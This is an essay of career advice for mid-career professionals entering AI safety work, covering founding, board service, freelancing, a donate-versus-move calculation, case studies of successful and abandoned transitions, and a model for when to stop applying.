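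Some experienced applicants have started their own projects. Linnik and Ismaili, for example, began working on a solution to the hiring problems described in *New talent is coming to AI safety*. There is no known count of others who have done this, or record of how their projects turned out.

Whether founding an organization is a sensible response to rejection depends on why employers said no. If they didn't recognize the applicant's old job titles, a working project may convince people who weren't convinced by a résumé. But if the applicant lacks context about the field, the new organization will lack it too, and funders may notice the gap.

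One machine learning engineer left a job in 2024, went through an incubator and started a company to automate safety research. The engineer and a co-founder raised $125,000, but computing and contractors would take more than half, and the rest would cover two Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Meanwhile, AI companies released tools that did some of the same things. Two partnerships ended within four months. In 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, a reason an employer might also give for rejecting a job applicant.

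Rapid progress in language models also helped cause the failure described in *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*. The founder had left a comfortable job in software development to start the company. This is a reason for founders to ask what will remain useful if the next generation of models can do most of the work. Access to confidential records or the trust of regulators, for example, should stay useful longer than a software tool.

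A would-be founder can start by writing a one-page plan that names the people who would use the work, then show it to two or three existing organizations and ask whether any would run it as a project. If one agrees, that may be faster than setting up a new organization. If they all think the work matters but none has time for it, the case for founding is stronger. The founder should also set a date and a level of savings at which to stop.

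### Advising and joining a board

An organization can ignore its advisers, but the directors on its governing board share legal responsibility for it, approve its budget and can usually dismiss its chief executive. An adviser may need only one useful specialty, while a director should be able to read accounts and disagree with a founder. Experienced outsiders can be especially useful on boards in AI safety, where staff, funders and directors often know one another.

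One person Successif advised began by volunteering for four organizations, offering experience in managing people and measuring impact. The commitments ranged from a two-hour workshop for a leadership team to an hour a week for three months. None of the four had advertised for help. The volunteer found the work by meeting people and offering each organization something specific to its needs. One AI safety organization eventually invited the volunteer onto its advisory board.

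Successif presents this as a success story and doesn't say how many similar offers organizations ignored. Still, the approach takes little effort to copy. A busy director can easily accept or refuse a specific offer, such as "I can review your plan for hiring ten people and mark the steps most likely to cause delays", but has to invent a task for someone who only says "I'd love to help".

Some advisory boards do little except lend an organization their members' names. Before joining a board, a professional can ask when it last met and what the organization changed as a result. Someone invited to become a director should read the latest accounts and ask about insurance against legal claims. Lawyers and accountants need to make clear whether they are giving general advice or taking on a client, because their professional insurance may not cover volunteer work.

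### Part-time and contract work

Small organizations often need a specialist only part-time. Four ten-person organizations might each need a finance director one day a week, and one experienced person could serve them all. Contracts also suit work with a clear end, such as reviewing security, drafting an employment policy or conducting an audit.

Government institutes are possible clients for freelancers. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, argues that the American, British and European bodies that oversee or test advanced AI need subcontractors or outside experts to do even their basic work. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help meet this need. But most of the demand is for people who can test models, and a new freelancer may find the institutes' purchasing rules harder than the work itself.

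Demand from nonprofits is less certain, as the web designer Emily Marais found when her volunteering led to no paid contract. She suggested interviewing people who hire about what stops them from using freelancers. They might worry about giving a stranger access to confidential material, or about how long it takes to explain the job. A freelancer could address both concerns by offering a fixed price for a small first task that needs no access to internal systems.

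An employment contract may restrict outside work and may also give the employer ownership of anything the employee writes. Part-time projects fail when the volunteer's main job gets busy. One professional who took up AI safety as a hobby published some work and influenced other people's research, but warned that the approach takes spare time and energy and might require a less demanding job.

### Working on AI risk from an existing profession

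People who wouldn't describe their work as AI safety make many decisions about AI. Hospital managers buy AI agents, for example, and insurers decide which AI failures to cover. A procurement lawyer could insist on contract terms that require a supplier to report serious incidents within three days and allow the customer to shut an agent down. The lawyer already has the authority to negotiate these terms and would lose it by resigning.

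This route requires influence over a real decision and enough context to know which dangers matter. A professional can start by listing the AI decisions their employer will make in the next six months and choosing one they could change. Showing the proposed change to someone who tests models would help, since a clause that sounds strict may be easy to satisfy without making anything safer.

A common mistake is to relabel ordinary compliance work as AI safety. For example, a rule that makes a bank's chatbot more polite does nothing to prevent loss of control over AI. Even a good contract at one hospital will have little effect on how AI companies train their models unless other buyers copy its terms or a regulator adopts them.

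### Donate or move: a worked example

Professionals with high salaries can also keep their jobs and donate. They can research organizations themselves. *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025) describes one donor's research into groups working on AI policy and advocacy. Members of Catalyze's network can choose for themselves or leave the choice to specialists.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier pay comparison, who receives $437,000 a year, could donate $100,000 a year. A nonprofit offers the engineer a job. If the engineer declines, the nonprofit will hire the next-best candidate, who costs $250,000 a year including taxes, benefits and office space. One unit of work is what that candidate would do in a year.

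If the engineer stays put, the nonprofit gets the candidate's work and the donation, which pays for 0.4 of another equally good person. If the engineer moves and stops donating, it gets only the engineer's work. Moving is therefore better only if the engineer would do more than 1.4 units, or be at least 40% better than the candidate. In general:

Break-even margin = yearly donation ÷ yearly cost of employing the next-best candidate

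| Yearly donation | How much better the mover must be |
|---|---|
| $25,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 40% |
| $250,000 | 100% |

An engineer who would be 10% better than the person otherwise hired adds 0.1 units by moving and 0.4 by donating. Moving is the better choice for an engineer who would be twice as good, because it adds 1.0 units.

Applicants rarely know how good the next-best candidate is. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* shows that much depends on how talent varies among applicants. It compares "light-tailed" distributions, in which the best people are not far ahead of the rest, with "heavy-tailed" ones, in which a few are extraordinary.

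If the quality of 500 job applicants follows a light-tailed exponential distribution, the best applicant's expected quality is about 17% higher than the second-best's, and the best applicant should still donate the $100,000 rather than move. If it follows a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution with a shape parameter of 2, the best applicant's expected quality is twice the second-best's, and the best applicant should move. Nobody has measured which distribution is closer to the truth. Both results also assume that employers can identify the best applicant. If they can't, the person they hire will have a smaller advantage.

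The same essay counts the cost of searching, using the example of Alice, a senior software engineer who would stop donating during a six-month search. With one set of invented, heavy-tailed numbers, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals still have reason to apply until there are more than 178,000. One more application costs Alice about $690, while the field benefits from another applicant only if that person adds more than $18,000 a year. The essay concludes that someone like Alice should donate unless she has strong evidence that she would be exceptional.

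That conclusion may be too favorable to donating. A reply in *Is earning to give more advantagious* points out that looking at one job alone is too narrow, because the candidate who misses out may do something useful elsewhere. If there is a 50% chance that the candidate does equally good AI safety work that nobody else would have done, moving gains another 0.5 units. The engineer should then move even if they are no better than the candidate.

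Large donors also reduce the value of small donations. Nottingham, in *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, argues against making donating the default, partly because of the donations expected from Anthropic's employees. If half of the engineer's $100,000 only replaced money that a larger donor would have given, the break-even margin would fall from 40% to 20%. If the engineer planned to give $100,000 a year for ten years but stopped after four, the donations would average $40,000 a year over the ten years, and the margin would fall to 16%.

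If the nonprofit would otherwise leave the job empty, the engineer's whole contribution counts, because there is no next-best candidate whose work would have to be subtracted. The nonprofit also might not find anyone to hire with the engineer's donation. An applicant with an offer can ask the hiring manager, "What will you do if I say no?" The applicant has a reason to stay in their current job and donate if someone nearly as good is waiting, and a reason to accept if the manager would have to restart a six-month search.

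## What accounts of completed, stalled and abandoned transitions show

Applicants can't compare a job offer with donating until they have an offer, and many wait a long time for one. Cameron Holmes, who managed software products in finance, decided in August 2023 to work on AI safety and started his first job in the field 17 months later. Jim Chapman, an urban planner, received 50 rejections before MATS hired him. A former software developer took a master's degree to prepare, applied for a year without getting an interview, and stopped.

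### Cameron Holmes's move into research management

Holmes has a master's degree in aerospace engineering and spent about ten years in London building data products for investment banks. He began by writing database code and ended up managing other product managers. He started reading seriously about AI safety during the pandemic, and by the summer of 2023 he wanted to work on it full time.

Holmes would not leave London, and he wanted a permanent job, which ruled out fellowships and short grants. His second daughter was born around this time. The family worked out in advance the minimum they needed to live on, and he kept his job and studied in the evenings.

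At first he mainly considered technical research. In early 2024 he took BlueDot's technical alignment course, and he kept working on his course project after the course ended. He enjoyed the project, but he recalls in 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* that it also showed him he was "technically very rusty" and perhaps the wrong person for research. He began applying for different kinds of jobs.

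Holmes spent some evenings on the project. If he had resigned to retrain for 18 months, he might have learned the same thing after spending the family's savings.

He applied for about 20 jobs, and at one point had sent ten applications without getting an interview. He found it harder to keep going for so long than to fit the work tests around his job. He enjoyed the tests, and because of them he decided that a couple of jobs he had been unsure about would suit him.

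MATS hired Holmes as a research manager in January 2025, at a much lower salary. In *About my Job*, he describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week to set goals, plan experiments and prepare for meetings with their research mentor. Research managers at MATS sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave himself six for managing people, four for supervising research, three for managing projects and two for life coaching. Shortly before leaving finance, he had helped run an internship program that involved similar work.

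He often found he could help by asking what the fellow should do first or what they were unsure about, even when he didn't understand the project in depth. Challenging a plan came less naturally to him. He had to remind himself that too much encouragement early on can lead a fellow to run experiments that reveal nothing.

Some hiring managers doubt that a project manager without a research background could manage research, and Holmes is evidence that one can. But he had an engineering degree and had been reading AI safety papers for at least two years. He also thinks a research manager needs a broad understanding of the field and of where each project fits. His case therefore doesn't show that a newcomer could learn the job in weeks.

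Holmes now manages research on the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. He wishes he had worked harder on his project, found a partner for it on his course, and moved faster. He thinks that if he had written down how much he would regret each choice under each outcome, he would have seen that bolder steps were less risky than they felt. That advice is easier to give after a success, and a temporary job that ended after three months could have been a serious problem for a family with a newborn.

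### Five other people who found paid work

Renn worked in communications for the Red Cross and the United Nations for more than ten years, including during the war in Ukraine. In early 2025 she spent a few months in San Francisco with friends who worked in technology, and came to think that AI safety might matter more than anything else. Her job search took five or six months, during which she found contract work with an AI research lab. An adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced her to the chief of staff at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk policy, who told her about a vacancy she had missed on the job boards. She got the job within weeks, and thinks the contract work strengthened her application. She now leads SaferAI's communications strategy.

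Nathan had managed $20 billion of investment funds, but his five years' experience falls short of the usual definition of mid-career. He was studying for two degrees when he looked for work in 2024, and did not have to leave a senior post. He filled in the "General Interest" form on the website of Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, and became its head of finance. He did little networking and calls himself very lucky. His main regret is doing nothing about AI safety for years, though he had believed since about 2019 that it was the most important work in the world.

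Jim Chapman was 57 and could soon have retired when he began looking for work in AI safety in late 2023. He had 30 years' experience in urban planning and nonprofits. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the search and talked to about 140 people, according to Chapman (2025), an account he wrote while still looking. He first applied for analyst jobs at two funders. He had assumed that little of his experience would be relevant in such a different field, so he didn't realize until around April 2024 that he could offer his existing management skills.

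Chapman then gained experience in the field. He drew up the first operations budget for the Centre for Effective Altruism as a contractor, took part in Catalyze Impact's incubator, and spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small research group he had met there. MATS hired him as operations director in June 2025. Three of the four references he gave came from this work, and MATS's leaders knew or had heard of every AI safety group on his résumé. He says he already had the core skills he offered MATS before he thought of changing career.

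A former school principal from Abu Dhabi took about 15 months to become an adviser at Successif, and logged more than 170 steps along the way, including job applications, courses and free consulting. One step was an offer of weekly mentoring to the director of an AI safety organization, which led to a seat on its advisory board. An adviser at Successif later referred the principal for the job there. The principal had already received an offer from an AI governance think tank, but that role would have left too little time for life outside work.

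Emily Marais, the freelance web designer who redesigned two AI safety websites as a volunteer, found her first offer in her email just after publishing an account of six months without a paid contract. In *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers*, Marais (2026) says she probably wouldn't have had an offer yet if she had been looking for a full-time job, because an organization risks much less by paying for a couple of days' work. A commenter who works in grantmaking was less sure, arguing that a short project doesn't justify thorough vetting, but if the work is poor, someone has to notice, find a replacement and have it redone.

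In July, Marais was still working out how to test whether organizations would use a directory of freelancers. She is not known to have taken a permanent job in the field.

### People who stopped or are still looking

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is the fullest known first-hand account of giving up on the switch. The writer studied philosophy at Oxford, worked in software for about five years, and was burned out by early 2023. They took a master's degree in international affairs, with scholarships, because many people doing interesting policy work in Canada had taken the same one. They also wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for an AI crisis, did a summer internship in government, and regularly sent research summaries to a senior official who had been looking for work on AI safety.

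After graduating, the developer applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every hiring organization linked to the International AI Safety Report. None offered an interview. A year after the internship ended, the developer no longer had the energy to continue.

The developer offers several explanations. Canada had few suitable jobs, and public spending cuts were likely. The plan was to help researchers and policymakers understand each other, but an employer would first have to believe that the two groups needed this help. The developer also had very little experience in policy, although researchers and officials kept saying "wow, you sound super-qualified". Such praise may be a poor guide to an applicant's chances when it comes from people who aren't hiring.

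SaferAI encouraged both Renn and the developer to apply for jobs. Renn was applying to do the work she had done for ten years, while the developer was trying to enter policy. That probably explains some of the difference in their outcomes, though the jobs and the competitors also differed.

Richard Möhn was doing alignment research, funded by an individual backer, when he left the field in 2020 and went back to software engineering. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he writes that his results weren't obviously good enough for the backer to keep funding him, and that he hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could have recommended him to other funders. As a freelancer, he also had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without income. A job application could take him up to a week.

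Möhn was an independent researcher, so readers can learn little from his account about leaving an employer. There is no known first-hand account by an experienced professional who took a job in AI safety and left soon afterward. Such people may exist, but writing about leaving would mean criticizing a recent employer whose opinion matters in the field. The nearest evidence is a secondhand report in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, where a commenter mentions that one of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and a need to earn money.

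Others are still looking for a role. One woman left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 without another job lined up, because she was too worn out to imagine one while still working. In *Not knowing how this ends*, she describes applying for jobs, incubators and programs in AI safety and several other causes, with occasional encouragement and regular rejections. She lists seven possible reasons for the rejections, including lack of expertise, poor networking and strong competition, but can't tell which are true. A reader thought she probably had the ability but lacked signs of belonging to the community, and advised her to send fewer, better applications.

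Mid-career people often hear advice meant for someone younger. A commenter on *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for*, who had more than nine years' work experience, noted that rejected applicants are told to gain experience elsewhere and come back, which is of little use to someone who has already gained it.

### Patterns in the accounts

| Person and earlier work | Main constraint | Time taken | Work in the field beforehand | Who helped | Latest known outcome |
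|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes, finance products, about 10 years | London and permanent jobs only | 17 months | A course project | A friend making the same move | Research manager, UK AI Security Institute |
| Renn, UN and Red Cross communications, over 10 years | None stated | 5–6 months | Contract work | A career adviser | Communications lead, SaferAI |
| Nathan, fund management, 5 years | Studying for two degrees | Searched during 2024 | Little | Nobody in particular | Head of finance, Goodfire |
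| Chapman, planning and nonprofits, 30 years | Few | About 18 months | Contracts and volunteering | Colleagues from an incubator | Operations director, MATS |
| Former principal, education and consulting, over 14 years | Needed stable work | About 15 months | Free consulting | A career adviser | Adviser, Successif |
| Marais, web design, years not stated | Had to keep earning | 6 months to a first offer | Two volunteer projects | Not stated | Freelancer |
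| Former developer, software, about 5 years | Lived in Canada | A degree, then a year of applying | Research summaries and a thesis | Officials and researchers | Stopped |
| Aviation professional, 20 years | Left without a job | Searching since September 2025 | None stated | Nobody in particular | Still searching |

All six people who found paid work used skills they already had, and none became a researcher. The developer, by contrast, tried to enter a new profession. But six cases can't show that retraining fails, and one of Coefficient Giving's grant recipients did move from software to AI safety research after taking a master's degree.

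Renn, Chapman, Marais and the principal had all done some work for an organization in the field before they received an offer. Renn says that working at SaferAI has shown her how much a side project helps a candidate who would otherwise have been rejected. In at least three cases, someone the applicant had met during the search also helped, by pointing out a job, making a referral or giving a reference.

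The developer had also produced work and made contacts, so doing both isn't enough on its own. One possible difference is that the developer's work went to an official and a university, while Chapman's went to organizations whose opinion MATS already trusted.

Money helped several of them keep going. Chapman could afford to work part-time and had no deadline, which he calls a privilege. Holmes and Marais kept earning, and the principal took what amounted to a sabbatical.

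Some of the most memorable details happened to only one person, so they are not a good basis for a plan. Nathan got his job through a general form, Holmes changed direction because a project went badly, and Chapman was hired after 50 rejections.

Three of the six found their first job in the field at MATS or Successif, which help other people enter it. This may be because such organizations are unusually willing to hire experienced outsiders, or because their staff are more likely to write about their own careers, since helping others change careers is part of the job.

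### Why success stories are easier to find

80,000 Hours chose three people who had found work, and ended the article by inviting readers to apply for career advice. The article therefore could not have included the developer. Even when no editor selects the accounts, successful people have more reason to write. They are often grateful, and their new employer may welcome the publicity. Someone still applying may worry that a future employer will read about their failures, and someone who has given up may no longer read the forums where such accounts appear.

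Published accounts can make success look much more common than it is if people who succeed are more likely to write them. Suppose 100 experienced people try to enter AI safety and 20 succeed. Half of those who succeed publish an account, but only one in 20 of the others does. Readers will find ten accounts of success and four of failure, and could conclude that 71% of attempts succeed when the true figure is 20%.

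Employees of AI safety organizations see an even more distorted picture. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* observed that employees mostly know the applicants who became their colleagues, a group with a "100% success rate", so they sincerely tell newcomers that getting hired is only a matter of time.

Hindsight also changes which steps seem important. The former principal published a list of 15 steps that had helped, out of more than 170, and warned readers that the path looked more logical afterward than it had felt at the time. If the principal had found a job through a different contact, the list would probably have been different. Chapman's first account is more reliable here because he recorded his hours, conversations and rejections before he knew how the search would end.

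The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* are less affected, since nobody had to succeed to take part. Seven of the 18 professionals (39%) had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. Some of the seven may have carried on and found work, so this is not a failure rate. Most of the 18 had responded to an article about hiring problems, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of people who reach that point could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

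Graduates of transition programs told the same interviewers that a meaningful number of their classmates had given up on the field, including people with long experience in technology and finance. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five of the 18 professionals had turned to building something of their own. An employer would record these cases as rejections, but someone collecting success stories might include them.

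Successif could produce a better estimate by contacting everyone who had a first advising session in a given month two years later.

### When to stop sending the same application

Chapman's experience seems to support applying until an application succeeds, while the developer's seems to support stopping sooner. A calculation with made-up numbers can help applicants decide whose situation is closer to their own.

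Suppose each application independently has a 3% chance of leading to an offer. The chance that 20 applications all fail is then 0.97^20, or about 54%. If all 20 fail, the next one still has a 3% chance, so the applicant has been unlucky and has no reason to change anything.

But applicants differ, and employers tend to judge the same applicant similarly. Suppose instead that half of applicants have a 6% chance of an offer per application and half have no chance, perhaps because no employer recognizes their experience. The average is still 3%. Over 20 applications, the first half each have a 71% chance of at least one offer and the rest have none, so the overall chance is only about 35%.

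In this case, rejections tell the applicant something. Someone with a 6% chance has a 29% chance of 20 rejections in a row, while someone with no chance is certain to get them. After 20 rejections, the probability of being an applicant with a 6% chance is:

(0.5 × 0.29) ÷ (0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.22

After 20 rejections, the chance that applications of this kind can succeed at all has fallen from 50% to about 22%. The chance that application 21 succeeds has fallen from 3% to about 1.3%, and another 20 of the same kind would have only a 16% chance of producing an offer. Chapman spent about four hours on each of his first 21 applications, so 20 more at that rate would take around 80 hours. Most applicants could use that time better by finishing a piece of work for someone in the field.

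Even 3% may be too high. Three of the employers that rejected Chapman told him they had received 130, 170 and 372 applications, so an average applicant's chance at each was between 0.3% and 0.8%. At 0.5% per application, someone who sends 20 applications has about a 10% chance of an offer.

It also matters how far each application got. Suppose that applicants with a 6% chance of an offer get past the first round a quarter of the time, while those with no chance do so only 5% of the time. After 20 rejections, the probabilities are very different:

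| Applications that got past the first round | Probability of having a 6% chance per application |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1% |
| 1 of 20 | 4% |
| 2 of 20 | 17% |
| 3 of 20 | 50% |
| 4 of 20 | 83% |
| 5 of 20 | 96% |

The developer, who never got an interview, belongs in the top row. Chapman had taken five work tests by the time he had 21 rejections, which puts him near the bottom row. He had good reason to continue, although the number of rejections alone would have been a reason to stop. At one point Holmes had no interviews from ten applications, and he did change the kind of job he applied for.

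After 20 failed applications, what an applicant should change depends on the stage at which they were rejected. If no application got past the first round, rewriting the cover letter again is unlikely to be enough. The applicant could try for jobs closer to their old profession, as Chapman did when he turned to operations. They could also offer an organization a small, defined piece of work and ask for a reference afterward. If neither is possible, a few days of paid freelance work may be a more realistic aim than a permanent post.

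An applicant who reaches the work tests but keeps failing them has a different problem, and feedback is more useful than another project. It can identify a skill that the applicant can practice in an afternoon. For example, Tarbell, which runs a journalism fellowship, told Chapman and other rejected applicants that the best candidates for an operations job had noticed they could not finish all three tasks in time and had chosen which to do first.

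The applicant can then test the change with ten new applications. On the same invented numbers, someone with a 6% chance of an offer has a 94% chance of getting past the first round at least once in those ten. If none of them gets that far, it makes sense to stop applying for that kind of job.

Applicants need a date and a level of savings at which to stop, because even someone with a good chance can run out of money before being hired. It helps to write down, before the first application, which former colleague they would call within a week of reaching either limit to ask about going back to their old work.
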